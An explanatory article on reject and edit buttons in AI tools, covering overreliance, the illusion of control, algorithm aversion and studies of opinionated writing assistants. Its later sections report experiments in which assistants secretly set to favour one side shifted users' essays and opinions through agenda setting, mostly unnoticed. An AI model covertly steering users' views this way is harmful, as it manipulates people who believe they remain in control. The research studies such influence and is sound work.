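# Reject and Edit Buttons in AI Tools: Feeling in Control, Overreliance and Human Review

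## What are reject and edit buttons supposed to protect?

Many AI tools show the user a sentence, a correction, a planned action or a diagnosis and let the user decide what to do with it. Veto power is the ability to reject, edit or undo an AI output before or after it takes effect. Users exercise it through buttons, keystrokes and confirmation windows.

Designers, companies and lawmakers count on reject and edit buttons to protect both the quality of the result and the person's own say in it. A person who can refuse a wrong answer can keep it from doing damage, and a person who can refuse a suggested opinion or plan should end up with a result that is still theirs. A result can be accurate without being what the person intended. For example, a letter may contain no errors and still argue for something its writer never set out to argue.

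Inline suggestions are the most common form of AI suggestion in people's writing, which is why Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied them in *Reactive Writers*. Someone types the first words of an e-mail, and grey text appears at the cursor with the rest of the sentence. The writer presses Tab to accept it or keeps typing to refuse it. Tracked edits work on text that already exists. A job applicant pastes in a cover letter, the AI marks each deletion and insertion in colour, and the applicant goes through the changes one by one or accepts them all.

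Permission prompts come from AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Before a coding agent deletes a folder, it prompts the programmer to allow or deny the command. Timing matters more here than with a sentence in a draft, because the folder may be impossible to recover. Other AI tools make recommendations that a professional may override. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a radiologist who opens a head scan on which software has highlighted a suspected bleed, reads the images, and corrects the AI-generated report if it is wrong.

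### Where the idea comes from

The belief that easy refusal keeps people in charge is older than these tools. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, drew up the first version of his interface rules in 1985. A later version, *The Eight Golden Rules of Interface Design* (Shneiderman, Plaisant and colleagues, 2016), advises designers to make actions easy to reverse, because users who know they can undo an error feel less anxious and try unfamiliar options. It also advises them to keep users in control, because experienced users want "the sense that they are in charge". The rules developed around software that carries out the user's commands. Users of such software mostly reverse their own actions, and they can often see at once when an action has gone wrong.

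In 1999 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research applied the idea to software that acts without being asked. Interface researchers were then divided over whether to build automated "agents" or better tools for direct manipulation. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* proposed combining the two. Three of its twelve principles concern refusing or correcting what the software does: users should be able to start and stop a service directly, bad guesses should cause them little trouble, and they should be able to refine what the software produces. His test case was LookOut, an add-on for the e-mail program Outlook. It searched an opened message for signs of a meeting, brought up the calendar and filled in an appointment, which the user could edit before saving. In its spoken mode, users could dismiss it by saying "not now" or "go away".

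Horvitz also worked out when such a program should act at all. Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the service, *B* the gain from acting when the user does want it, and *C* the loss from acting when the user does not. Setting his expected values for acting and for waiting equal gives a threshold:

*p\** = *C* / (*B* + *C*)

Suppose wanted help has a benefit of 6 units and an unwanted window does 4 units of harm. The program should then act whenever *p*, the probability that the user wants help, is above 0.4. If one-key dismissal cuts the harm to 1 unit, the threshold drops to one seventh, or about 0.14. Easy rejection therefore protects the user but also justifies more bad guesses.

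That trade-off is reasonable for LookOut, because users know without checking whether they want a calendar at that moment. But knowing what they want doesn't tell users whether a diagnosis or a legal citation is right.

Twenty years after Horvitz, a Microsoft team and a University of Washington colleague gathered the advice that had accumulated since. In *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019) reduced 168 candidate recommendations to 18 guidelines, eight of which map to Horvitz's principles. Guideline 8 is to make unwanted AI services easy to dismiss or ignore, as with shopping recommendations low on a page that customers can scroll past. Guideline 9 is to make it easy to edit, refine or recover when the AI is wrong, as when a voice assistant shows a new reminder with the words "Tap to Edit" beneath it. The team had 49 design practitioners try the guidelines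 on 20 products and judge whether the guidelines were relevant and clear. The team did not test whether users with such buttons let fewer errors through. In *Guidelines for human-AI interaction design*, Microsoft warns against treating the list as a simple checklist and says that more guidelines may be needed as AI capabilities grow.

### Four outcomes

For outputs that are either right or wrong, accepting and rejecting give four outcomes. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft review of about 50 papers, arrange them in a grid:

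| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| AI output is right | Correct reliance on the AI | Underreliance |
| AI output is wrong | Overreliance | Correct self-reliance |

Overreliance means accepting AI output that is wrong, or letting the AI make decisions it should not make. Underreliance means rejecting or changing output that was right. The distinction dates back at least to 1997, when Parasuraman and Riley described "misuse" and "disuse" of automation as opposite failures. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that overreliance is a behaviour rather than a feeling. A programmer who is sceptical of AI still overrelies on it by accepting code with a security hole.

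Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking it oneself. It is one cause of overreliance, and good systems encourage it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, point out that when a system works reliably, it is rational for people to shift their attention elsewhere, and that a long run without trouble can then make them careless. Deferral is the broadest of these terms. It covers any case of going along with the AI's proposal, whether or not a right answer exists and whether or not going along was wise.

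Two rates summarise how people use a veto. The approval rate is the share of AI outputs or requests that users accept, and the detection rate is the share of wrong or harmful outputs that reviewers reject. A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people accept too much, because a careful reviewer of a good system will also have one. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) lists three criteria for calling acceptance excessive. The first is whether acceptance exceeds the system's accuracy, and the second is whether it is higher for wrong suggestions than for right ones. The third and most demanding also depends on what the user would have answered without help.

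People may accept an AI's suggestion because they already agree with it. A doctor who would have made the same diagnosis alone also presses "accept". Some experimenters therefore collect a first answer before they show the AI's, as Ibrahim and colleagues describe, and count how often people switch. For numerical estimates, they can compute the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves towards the AI's figure divided by the distance between that figure and the person's first guess. Someone who guesses 100, sees the AI's 140 and settles on 130 has a weight of advice of 0.75.

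Passi and colleagues point out that the grid works only if somebody knows the right answer and the output is wholly right or wholly wrong. Much of what generative AI produces meets neither condition. They also note that the grid judges people by outcomes, and cite an example from Fok and Weld in which a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure and follows the AI into one of its rare errors, that is classed as overreliance, even though following the AI was the sensible policy. Fok and Weld would instead judge the person's strategy, by whether they relied on the AI where it could be expected to do better. This seems the fairer test of a person's judgement, though it doesn't reduce the harm the error causes.

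### What a veto needs in order to work

A reject button stops a wrong output only if several conditions are met. Sterz and colleagues name four for a person who oversees an AI system: the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and the intention to do the job properly. Gaube and colleagues make finer distinctions, asking whether the right information is available, whether the person detects it and interprets it correctly, whether the person can act, and whether the intervention is feasible. These requirements form five steps when listed in the order a user meets them.

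1. The person looks at the output. Dull work undermines this. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders.
2. The person has a standard independent of the AI's answer, such as their own reading of the scan, the original document or a test. A judge who has seen a high risk score for a defendant becomes more alert to facts that fit the score. Cognitive forcing, meaning interface steps that make people think before they can accept, such as recording their own answer first, is an attempt to supply this standard.
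3. The person notices the problem. Gaube and colleagues treat this as the detection of a signal, which gets harder when the signs are hidden, late or scattered across several systems.
4. The person can afford to disagree. People who must file a report after every override may let a doubtful output stand, and productivity targets can reward quick acceptance.
5. The rejection takes effect. Sterz and colleagues use the word "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to do something, such as a broken stop button, or a decision in a workplace that disregards the reviewer's decisions by default.

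A veto works only if all five steps succeed, so modest weaknesses compound. Suppose, for illustration, that each step succeeds four times out of five, given that the earlier ones did. The veto then works about one time in three (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). A review process can therefore look decent at every step and still miss most errors.

People can stop reviewing an AI tool's suggestions even when they are still able to reject them. Up to about the fourth sentence, two of the 19 writers whom Bhat and colleagues interviewed read each suggestion in full before accepting it. Then they came to trust the assistant and, as they described it, began "hitting tab when the suggestion appeared without reading the entire sentence". They could still decline every suggestion and delete every word, but they could not notice problems in the parts they had not read.

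When this happens in a formal process, it is nominal review, often called rubber-stamping, in which a person approves the output without examining it. Gaube and colleagues warn of an "illusion of human control" when an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. The warning has some legal relevance because the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

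### Feeling in control and having influence

Perceived control is how much users feel they determine the result, and researchers usually measure it with questionnaires or interviews. In *From Use to Oversight* (2026), a study of AI writing assistants, one participant explained the feeling by saying "I could reject all of them or I could choose an option". The buttons did allow this, but that does not show how different the finished text would have been with a different assistant.

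A user's actual influence is how much the result depends on their own views rather than on what the AI proposes. To measure it, researchers randomly vary the AI's output. Suppose 200 people write about social media, and a coin toss decides whether each person gets an assistant that favours social media or one that criticises it. Apart from chance differences, the two groups start with the same mix of opinions. If their essays then lean in opposite directions, the assistants caused the gap, even if the writers report feeling in control. If the essays follow the writers' earlier opinions whichever assistant they had, the writers kept their influence over the result.

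Research on dummy controls gives some reason to doubt that people's feeling of control reliably matches the control they have, so one measurement may not cover both. That evidence is weaker than it once seemed. *The Illusion of Control*, a 2018 paper by Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues, reported that people were more satisfied with a social media feed when it had control settings, whether or not the settings worked. *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, by Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), tested this again with 762 US adults and a "popularity" slider whose dummy version did not sort posts by popularity. Satisfaction rose only slightly, far less than in the earlier study, and only among people who used the slider. Even so, researchers cannot distinguish the small effect of a dummy control from the effect of a working one using self-ratings alone.

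A veto over each item also gives the user no say over which items the system offers, and no improvement to the five steps would change that. If an assistant suggests three arguments for an essay, the writer can accept or reject them in eight combinations, but none includes an argument the assistant never showed. The writer can add one by hand, but only if they think of it. Influence gained by choosing which options or ideas a person considers is called agenda setting. Bhat and colleagues found that writers were confident they could refuse any suggestion, but the writers "could not choose which AI ideas they saw".

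The 2019 guidelines already distinguished correcting single outputs from global control, which guideline 17 covers through settings for what the system monitors and how it behaves. Amershi and colleagues added the word "global" because several of their evaluators confused the two.

Khan, Ali and Huang (2026), in *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI*, divided the global part further. They built Spotme, a browser assistant that follows a person's screen, speech and clicks while they work with a data dashboard. The 16 participants could set what Spotme perceived separately from whether it stayed silent, asked first or helped directly. An audit view also showed some of the times Spotme had withheld a suggestion, so users could object to the lack of one, which a reject button doesn't let them do.

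Some users want this wider say. In *From Semantic Editing Intentions to Persistent Parametric Controls for AI-Assisted Image Editing* (2026), participants liked being able to adjust or remove the AI's edits, but one worried that constant suggestions could steer the work and thought it "important that you can turn it off completely". In the survey *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), 78.9% of participants wanted some influence over system prompts, the standing instructions that shape a chatbot's answers, while 12.8% wanted none. Many also thought full control could be risky, and one participant worried in particular about users with mental health problems.

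## Why does being able to reject or edit feel like control?

### Choosing a lottery ticket

People sometimes act as if making a choice improved their luck. The psychologist Ellen Langer named this tendency in her 1975 paper *The Illusion of Control*, a title Vaccaro and colleagues later reused for their study of feed settings. She defined the illusion as expecting to succeed more often than the odds justify. She argued that people treat a game of chance as if skill mattered when it has features of skilled tasks, such as choice, familiarity, competition and involvement.

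*Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021) describes two of Ellen Langer's lottery experiments. In one, office workers paid $1 for a ticket, a card with a picture of a football player. Some picked their own card and others took the one they were handed. Before the draw, Langer offered to buy the tickets back. People who had picked their card asked for $8.67 on average, and the others asked for $1.96. In the other experiment, nobody picked a ticket. Some people learned their three numbers over several days, while others learned them all at once. Langer then offered everyone a swap for a ticket with clearly better odds. Of those who had learned their numbers gradually, 64% kept the worse ticket, compared with 32% of the rest.

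Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion*, point out that the choosers may have asked more for their tickets because they liked the player on their card, or dreaded selling a ticket that went on to win. Their 17 experiments, with 10,825 participants, tested people's expectations more directly. In one lottery, people who chose their numbers rated their chance of winning at 5.49 on a nine-point scale, and people with randomly drawn numbers rated theirs at 5.45. In another, participants could bet up to $0.50. When all the numbers had the same odds, choosers and non-choosers both bet $0.18 on average. When some numbers had better odds, so that choosing helped, choosers bet $0.25 and non-choosers $0.20.

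A small gap did appear when people estimated the odds that their box, one of three identical ones, held a prize. Those who had chosen their box put the odds at 35.6% on average, and those who hadn't put them at 32.1%. About three quarters of participants gave the correct odds. The gap came from a minority who believed from the start that some boxes were luckier, and who took a lucky one if they could choose. Monson, James and colleagues (2024), in *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?*, repeated the three-box experiment with 3,064 people. The share who gave the boxes unequal odds was 20.7% before anyone had a box, 22.2% after a random allocation and 22.0% after a free choice. Superstitious beliefs, such as faith in horoscopes, predicted unequal odds much better than choosing did.

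The narrow claim that picking a ticket makes it seem likelier to win has found little support. Clark and Wohl accept that choosing changes very little by itself, but they wonder whether the newer experiments test a fair version of the idea, since real lottery players pick birthdays and other numbers that already mean something to them. Liking, ownership and fear of regret could still explain why people in Langer's study held on to tickets they had chosen. These motives may matter more for AI tools than beliefs about luck. Someone who picks one of three AI-written openings for a speech may grow attached to it without judging it to be good.

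A reject button also differs from a lottery ticket because it gives people real control. The betting results suggest that people notice such control and respond to it, but they don't show whether the response is in proportion to how much control people have.

### Forecasts that people could adjust

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) studied people's reluctance to use an algorithm once they know it makes mistakes, even if it is more accurate than they are. Participants estimated how real American high school students had ranked on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. They could rely on a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Before making 20 forecasts, they chose once whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own.

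In the first study, 32% of participants chose the model when they had to use its forecasts unchanged. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it, and when they could overrule any 10 of the 20 forecasts, 73% did.

The second study allowed much smaller adjustments. When people couldn't change the model's forecasts, 47% chose to use it, compared with 71% when they could move the forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 71% when the limit was 5, and 68% when it was 2. Two percentiles is small compared with a typical error of 17.5, and people with that limit used only 1.33 of it on average. People seem to want some say over the result, and within this range they hardly cared how much.

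Two later experiments found the same pattern with other tasks. In *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* (Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues, 2021), German students predicted share prices, which averaged €100. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025), participants recruited online predicted hourly bike rentals, which averaged 190. The table compares their results with those of the two original studies.

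| Forecasting task | People in the study | Permitted adjustment | Chose the fixed model | Chose the adjustable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test ranks, first study | 288 | 10 percentiles | 32% | 76% |
| Test ranks, second study | 816 | 2 percentiles | 47% | 68% |
| Share prices | 157 | €5 | 44% | 69% |
| Bike rentals | 280 | 50 bikes | 51% | 74% |

Both teams also tested other ways to get people to choose the algorithm. Gubaydullina and colleagues let one group decide how much weight the algorithm gave to market sentiment. In that group, 58% chose the algorithm, which was not significantly more than the 44% who chose it when they had no influence. With about 50 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Bohlen and colleagues showed some participants charts of how the model used each fact. Of those participants, 64% chose the model, only slightly more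 than the 60% who chose it without the charts. Having the final say over the answer seems to matter more to people than understanding the model.

The effect doesn't depend on distrust of machines. In a further experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues offered some people another person's forecasts instead of the model's. Letting people adjust the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who accepted the human's forecasts from 21% to 41%, and the model's from 46% to 69%. People apparently dislike committing to any adviser they know can make mistakes.

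A third study with the test ranks had two rounds. People who could adjust the model's forecasts in the first round were more satisfied than people who had to use them unchanged, and they rated the model's accuracy higher relative to their own. For the second round, 30% of them chose to leave the forecasts entirely to the model, compared with 12% of those who had been unable to adjust anything. Part of this difference may instead be because people who couldn't adjust the forecasts had made none of their own, so they hadn't seen how badly they would do. Still, being able to adjust the forecasts seems to have made some people more willing to rely on the model alone.

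In all these experiments, participants decided once whether to rely on a model for a whole series of forecasts. Users of a writing assistant or a coding agent decide again at each output. The results therefore better explain why an edit button makes people more willing to adopt a tool than why they accept a particular sentence or command.

*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) looked at individual outputs. Its 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, did the test-rank task with recommendations from either an algorithm or another person, and knew that the two were equally accurate on average. Even when they couldn't change the recommendation, they chose the algorithm 66% of the time. Being able to adjust it raised that by 7 percentage points, and raised their confidence in the forecasts they submitted from 41 to 48 out of 100. But their adjustments made the forecasts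 less accurate. They changed recommendations with large errors less often, and by less, than those with small errors. They got no feedback during the task, so they had little chance to learn that their edits were reducing accuracy.

### Permission to publish

Research on privacy offers more direct evidence that control can make people careless. In *Misplaced Confidences*, published in 2013, Laura Brandimarte, Alessandro Acquisti and George Loewenstein asked students to answer questions for a profile on a new campus website. Some students learned that the site would publish every profile, and others that it would publish a randomly chosen half. The second group was less willing to answer the sensitive questions, even though their profiles were half as likely to be published. The researchers thought this was because the random draw took away the students' control over publication.

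Another of their experiments used a survey with intrusive questions. Some participants read that answering a question counted as permission to publish the answer. Others could answer first and then tick a box to permit publication. People with the tick box disclosed more and generally gave permission. The box let them decide whether an answer appeared, but not who would read it or what readers would do with it. They responded to their control over publication and gave too little thought to the risk that remained once an answer was published.

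The closest parallel among AI tools is the permission prompt. It lets a person decide whether an agent can read their mailbox, but not what the agent later does with the messages. Deliberately granting access may make the person worry less about that later use. Writers have a similar gap in control when an AI tool sets the agenda.

The parallel with the privacy experiments is weaker for factual errors. If a doctor notices that a diagnosis is wrong, rejecting it removes the risk the button is meant to remove. The students also knew their own secrets and only had to judge the danger of revealing them, whereas a user of an AI tool often doesn't know whether the output is right. The experiments make it plausible that having a veto makes people less careful, but they can't show how often this happens with AI or how large the effect is.

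### Feeling in control and feeling like the author

Psychologists distinguish two feelings that an edit button might support. The sense of agency is the feeling of controlling one's actions and, through them, what happens. Psychological ownership is the feeling that something is "mine", whether or not one legally owns it. The two usually occur together, but not always. For example, a film editor may feel in full control of the cutting and still regard the film as the director's.

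Studies of AI tools mostly measure both agency and perceived control with questionnaires. Laboratory researchers also use an indirect measure of agency called intentional binding. In 2002 Patrick Haggard and colleagues found that when people press a key and a tone follows, they perceive the two as closer together in time than they are. Involuntary movements do not have this effect. Researchers can therefore ask people to judge the timing and treat a shorter perceived gap as a sign of stronger agency, though psychologists dispute whether it measures only that feeling. The method works better for a key press with an immediate effect than for an hour spent revising a report.

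In *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, Joshi and Vogel measured ownership by averaging four answers, each from 0 to 100, about personal ownership, responsibility, personal connection and emotional connection. A single score can hide differences in what people feel they own. In *Where Do I 'Add the Egg?'*, Carrera, Thomas-Mitchell and Wigdor (2025) interviewed 18 writers and distinguished ownership of style, concept and effort. Each writer had used one of three assistants with identical functions, presented as a conversation partner, a set of tools or a kind of magic. The conversation partner made writers more aware of what the AI had contributed to the ideas, so the way an assistant is presented can affect whose work people feel it is, even when the buttons are the same.

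The power to refuse doesn't guarantee a feeling of authorship. Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026), in *Who Owns the Text?*, built an editor that gave writers a great deal of control over suggestions. It made a suggestion only when the writer asked, never more than a sentence at a time, and the writer could accept it with a key press or ignore it. In their study, 176 people wrote an e-mail without AI, a proposal with ordinary AI suggestions and a cover letter with suggestions from "Emma", a writing coach. Ownership was about 1 point lower for the proposal than for the e-mail on a seven-point scale, and 0.85 points lower for the cover letter, while reported workload fell by about 0.9 points. Because each kind of help came with a different kind of document, some of the drop may be due to the documents, as people may feel less attached to a proposal than to an e-mail.

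In a cleaner comparison from the same study, half the participants got suggestions matched to a sample of their own earlier writing. Their sense of ownership was about 0.43 points higher than the other half's, even though the AI-suggested share of their text was also about 5 percentage points higher. A designer who judged the tool by ownership ratings alone would count this as a gain in the writer's control.

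Effort also raises people's sense of ownership. Joshi and Vogel had 29 people write prompts from which an AI generated short stories. In one version, anyone whose prompt was under 150 words had to hold down the submit button, for up to a minute if the prompt was very short. In another, they had to move a slider up and down, up to 225 times. The median ownership score was 28 with an ordinary button, 41 with the held button and 47.5 with the slider. Median prompt length also rose, from 15 words to 35 and 49, so people did contribute more to the stories. But ownership was more closely related to how mentally demanding people found the task (a correlation of 0.50) than to prompt length (0.28). One participant reported a slightly deeper connection to the story because "I sort of had to work for it". Everyone used the ordinary button first, so practice may account for some of the increase.

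In a follow-up with 30 new people, the AI also suggested how to expand the prompt. With the held button and the slider, median prompt length grew to about 150 words, but ownership was not significantly higher than in the first experiment. Earlier studies that Joshi and Vogel review found that writers felt more ownership when they worked suggestions into the text by hand than when the software inserted them. Writers also felt less ownership when the suggestions were whole paragraphs instead of sentences.

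Based on these findings, designers could strengthen the feeling of authorship by shortening suggestions, having people insert them manually, using a familiar style or requiring more work. Inserting text manually may also make people read more carefully, but repeatedly moving a slider adds nothing to a story. A stronger feeling of ownership therefore has to be checked against what the person contributed, as does the confidence of the writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed.

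### Overcoming distrust or lowering the guard

If people wrongly avoid an accurate algorithm, letting them adjust it slightly may improve their results, even when their adjustments add some error. Dietvorst and colleagues write that "we may have to accept this error so that, overall, people make less error."

A little algebra shows how much damage is acceptable. Let *a* be the share of people who use the algorithm when they can't change it, and *b* the share who use it when they can. Let *G* be the amount by which the algorithm's average error is smaller than people's own, and *d* the error that their edits add. Editing lowers the overall error if *b*(*G* − *d*) is greater than *aG*, which gives

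*d* < *G*(1 − *a*/*b*)

In the last round of the two-round study, people who relied on their own forecasts were off by 24.5 percentiles and people who used the model unchanged by 18.2, so *G* is 6.3. With the shares of 47% and 71% from the second study, edits could add about 2.1 percentiles of error before they cancelled the benefit. People who could adjust by at most 10 percentiles were off by 17.9, so their edits did no harm. People who could adjust freely were off by 20.25, which is 2.05 more than with the unchanged model and close to that limit. This is only a rough guide, because the figures come from two studies and participants in the last round chose their own method. It suggests that limiting edits can be wise when the algorithm is clearly better than its users.

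This trade-off depends on people having been reluctant to use the algorithm. Where an employer already requires everyone to use it, *a* equals *b* and the allowance is zero. Editing then improves accuracy only if people's edits remove more error than they add. Many AI tools are now close to this situation because they come switched on in software people already use.

People may also check less because they know they could step in. The Zurich results fit this explanation, since confidence rose while participants corrected the worst recommendations least. But the results don't establish it, because people who couldn't adjust a recommendation had no reason to examine it, so there was no baseline for comparison. Participants may instead have checked as carefully as they could but been unable to tell which recommendations were bad.

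An experiment could tell these explanations apart in a given workplace. For example, an insurer that gives its staff AI summaries of claims could plant known errors in some of them, then randomly choose which staff can edit the summaries and which can only report mistakes to a colleague. Both groups would get the same reward for each error they find. The insurer would record how often staff open the original claims, how many planted errors they find and how confident they are. If staff who can edit find the summaries more acceptable than the other group does, but open the claims just as often and catch as many errors, the edit button has overcome distrust without reducing vigilance. If they open fewer claims and miss more errors while feeling more confident, the button has made them less vigilant.

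More people could use the summaries while fewer check them. The insurer would then also need to compare the accuracy of the finished work with that of staff working without the AI and of the AI working alone. An opinion piece has no errors to plant, so the test is whether writers follow an assistant's randomly chosen slant more or less closely when they can edit the draft than when they must accept or reject the whole draft.

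## Do writers who can refuse suggestions keep their own ideas?

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) measured how closely writers follow a slanted assistant when they can refuse every word it offers. They asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences in reply to an online post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant that ran on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue either for or against social media, chosen at random for each writer. When a writer paused for about a second and a half, a suggestion appeared in grey text. The writer could accept it one word at a time, ask for a different one or keep typing.

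Another 500 people then judged what each sentence argued. People who wrote alone argued that social media is bad for society in 38% of their sentences and good in 28%. Compared with this control group, writers with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is good, and writers with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Some of the change carried over into a survey after the task, in which 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group.

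Blind acceptance doesn't explain the result, because writers typed 63% of their sentences entirely themselves and took only 11.5% whole from the assistant. About one in four accepted nothing. Haste explains part of the result. On a scale from −1 (social media is bad) to 1 (it is good), the essays of people who finished in under 160 seconds differed from the control group's by 0.38 on average, compared with 0.20 for people who took four to six minutes. The slower writers had ample time to write five sentences, but their essays still shifted towards the assistant's side.

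Few of the writers noticed the assistant's slant. When it argued for their own side, 10% disagreed that its suggestions were balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% when it argued against them. Only about one in five of those it argued against thought it had affected their argument. The division between these groups is approximate because the researchers asked people about their earlier opinions only after the task.

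### From having ideas to judging them

Those results don't explain how people who type most of their sentences themselves still end up with a different essay. To investigate, Bhat and colleagues had 19 new writers from the US and UK use the same platform, again with a randomly chosen favourable or critical assistant, and interviewed each of them straight afterwards. The interviewer replayed the session, showing the text as it grew and each suggestion as it appeared, and stopped at important moments to ask what the writer had been thinking or planning to write. The team also analysed 1,291 logged sessions from the 2023 experiment, 829 with the GPT-3 assistant and 462 without.

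The team used the interviews to develop a model of "reactive writing", in which people respond to suggestions more than they search for ideas of their own. It begins with *attention capture*. Writers often stop typing to work out what to say next, but on this platform stopping also made suggestions appear in grey text. One person described the switch: "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." This person, a trained writer, tried typing fast enough to keep suggestions from appearing.

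Next, the writer decides whether to keep the suggestion, a step called *agreement-governed inclusion*. "For me, suggestions are more like a default," one writer said. Writers mostly asked themselves whether they agreed with a sentence, which takes less effort than forming a view and putting it into words. Some kept sentences they wouldn't have written, simply because the sentences didn't contradict anything they meant to say. Good prose also persuaded writers to accept suggestions, and one took the vocabulary as a sign of someone who had researched the subject.

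In the last stage, *post-hoc personalisation*, writers shortened the text they had accepted, replaced "however" with "but" or added examples from their own lives. One writer accepted two general sentences about social media and then drew on personal experience to explain how it connects people. Another said of the result, "It's the same ideas, but just written differently."

People who edit a suggestion often keep its framing because they look for what is wrong with the sentence in front of them. One writer, unsure whether the benefits of social media outweighed the harms, deleted "overall" from the claim that "overall, social media is good for society". The edit was meant to bring the sentence closer to the writer's view, but it kept the claim that social media is good, and nothing in the sentence pointed to the arguments it left out.

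Rejecting a suggestion didn't remove its effect. One writer who disagreed with a suggestion said "it made me want to push back at it" and wrote about the same topic from the negative side. Another rejected a suggestion and then wanted to put a personal spin on it. In both cases the assistant supplied the topic of the next sentence, but a count of accepted words would not measure this influence.

### Why writers felt uninfluenced

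Writers took being able to refuse suggestions as evidence that their ideas were still their own. The writer who deleted "overall" denied that the AI had influenced the essay, because "in the end I chose not to use some of its suggestions". Another admitted that the text had moved away from its original neutral position but was comfortable with that, saying, "I always thought that if I disagreed with it, I could take it back."

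But the writer who spoke of the "same ideas" had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media. The assistant kept suggesting fake news, mental health and harassment, and the writer accepted these points because "no matter how negative the suggestions were, they weren't wrong!"

Suppose a writer believes that social media has four serious harms and four real benefits, but the assistant suggests only the harms. The writer checks each suggestion, agrees with it and accepts it. The writer believes every sentence in the resulting essay, but the essay is one-sided because it omits the benefits they also believe in. Checking each sentence can't reveal this problem, because no sentence is wrong. The writer would have to stop and ask what is missing, but the next suggestion appears when they pause.

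This is agenda setting, a term Bhat and colleagues borrow from research on the news. The political scientist Bernard Cohen observed that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is very good at telling them what to think about. Newspaper readers know that an editor chose the stories. For the writers interviewed, the choice of topics was harder to see because the suggestions appeared in the middle of their own sentences.

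Not all the writers went along with the assistant. Three of the 19 found it a constant intrusion, and one of those three suspected that its suggestions served an agenda. The interviews relied on the writers' memories of their own thoughts, prompted by a replay, so they are better evidence of how influence can happen than of how often it does.

### Suggested topics in the logs

In the logs, writers with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it on average but spent only about 7.5% less time writing, finishing in roughly 250 seconds instead of 269. The median writer with an assistant accepted 28 words of a 112-word essay and finished about 10% sooner than the median writer without AI.

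Reading suggestions took up much of the time they could have saved. Suggestions were on screen for 109 to 112 seconds per session. Bhat and colleagues calculated from the control group's pauses that suggestions would have been visible to those writers for 72 seconds. The difference of at least 37 seconds is a cautious estimate of the extra time people spent evaluating suggestions. They probably also spent some of the other 72 seconds reading suggestions instead of thinking.

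To trace ideas, the team used language models to sort the suggestions and the writers' text into 20 topics, such as privacy, loneliness and activism. They then tested how well the suggestions on a topic predicted what people wrote about it, first in the whole essay and then only in the words people had typed themselves.

| Relationship between suggestions and text | Whole essay | Self-written text only |
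|---|---|---|
| Rise in a topic's share of the text for each extra percentage point of suggestions | 0.64 points | 0.24 points |
| Extra words on a topic for each suggestion about it | 4.43 | 1.95 |
| Odds of writing about a topic after seeing at least one suggestion on it | 3.97 times as high | 1.65 times as high |

For example, if 20% of people would mention a topic without any suggestion, odds 3.97 times as high would raise that to about 50%, and odds 1.65 times as high to about 29%. Addiction and distraction accounted for 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the finished text in that group. A topic's share of the suggestions explained 85% of the variation in its share of the whole text, and 51% of the variation in its share of the part people wrote themselves.

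These figures probably overstate the effect of the suggestions. The assistant continued whatever the writer had begun, so someone already writing about bullying would have seen more suggestions about bullying. People who write more also pause more, so they see more suggestions. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their work is not strictly causal.

The comparison between groups avoids this problem because people were assigned to the assistants at random. People with the critical assistant devoted more of their text to addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote alone, and people with the favourable one wrote more about global connections and about friends and family. Both groups also covered a narrower range of topics than the control group. The assistants changed what people wrote about, though the table can't show exactly how much of the change came from each suggestion.

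### Opinions that moved without an accepted word

Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University, working with Jakesch, Bhat and others, tested whether such assistants also change what people believe. The team published two experiments, with 2,582 participants in total, in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes how the experiments worked.

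In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in schools. Some wrote alone. Others received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments, then wrote without the assistant. Afterwards everyone answered a survey that included unrelated questions to disguise its purpose.

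People who wrote with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than the control group on a five-point scale. The assistant also changed opinions more than the list did, so new information alone doesn't explain the shift. Part of the difference between the assistant and the list may be due to attention, since people may have skimmed the list, while the assistant's grey text kept reappearing as they wrote.

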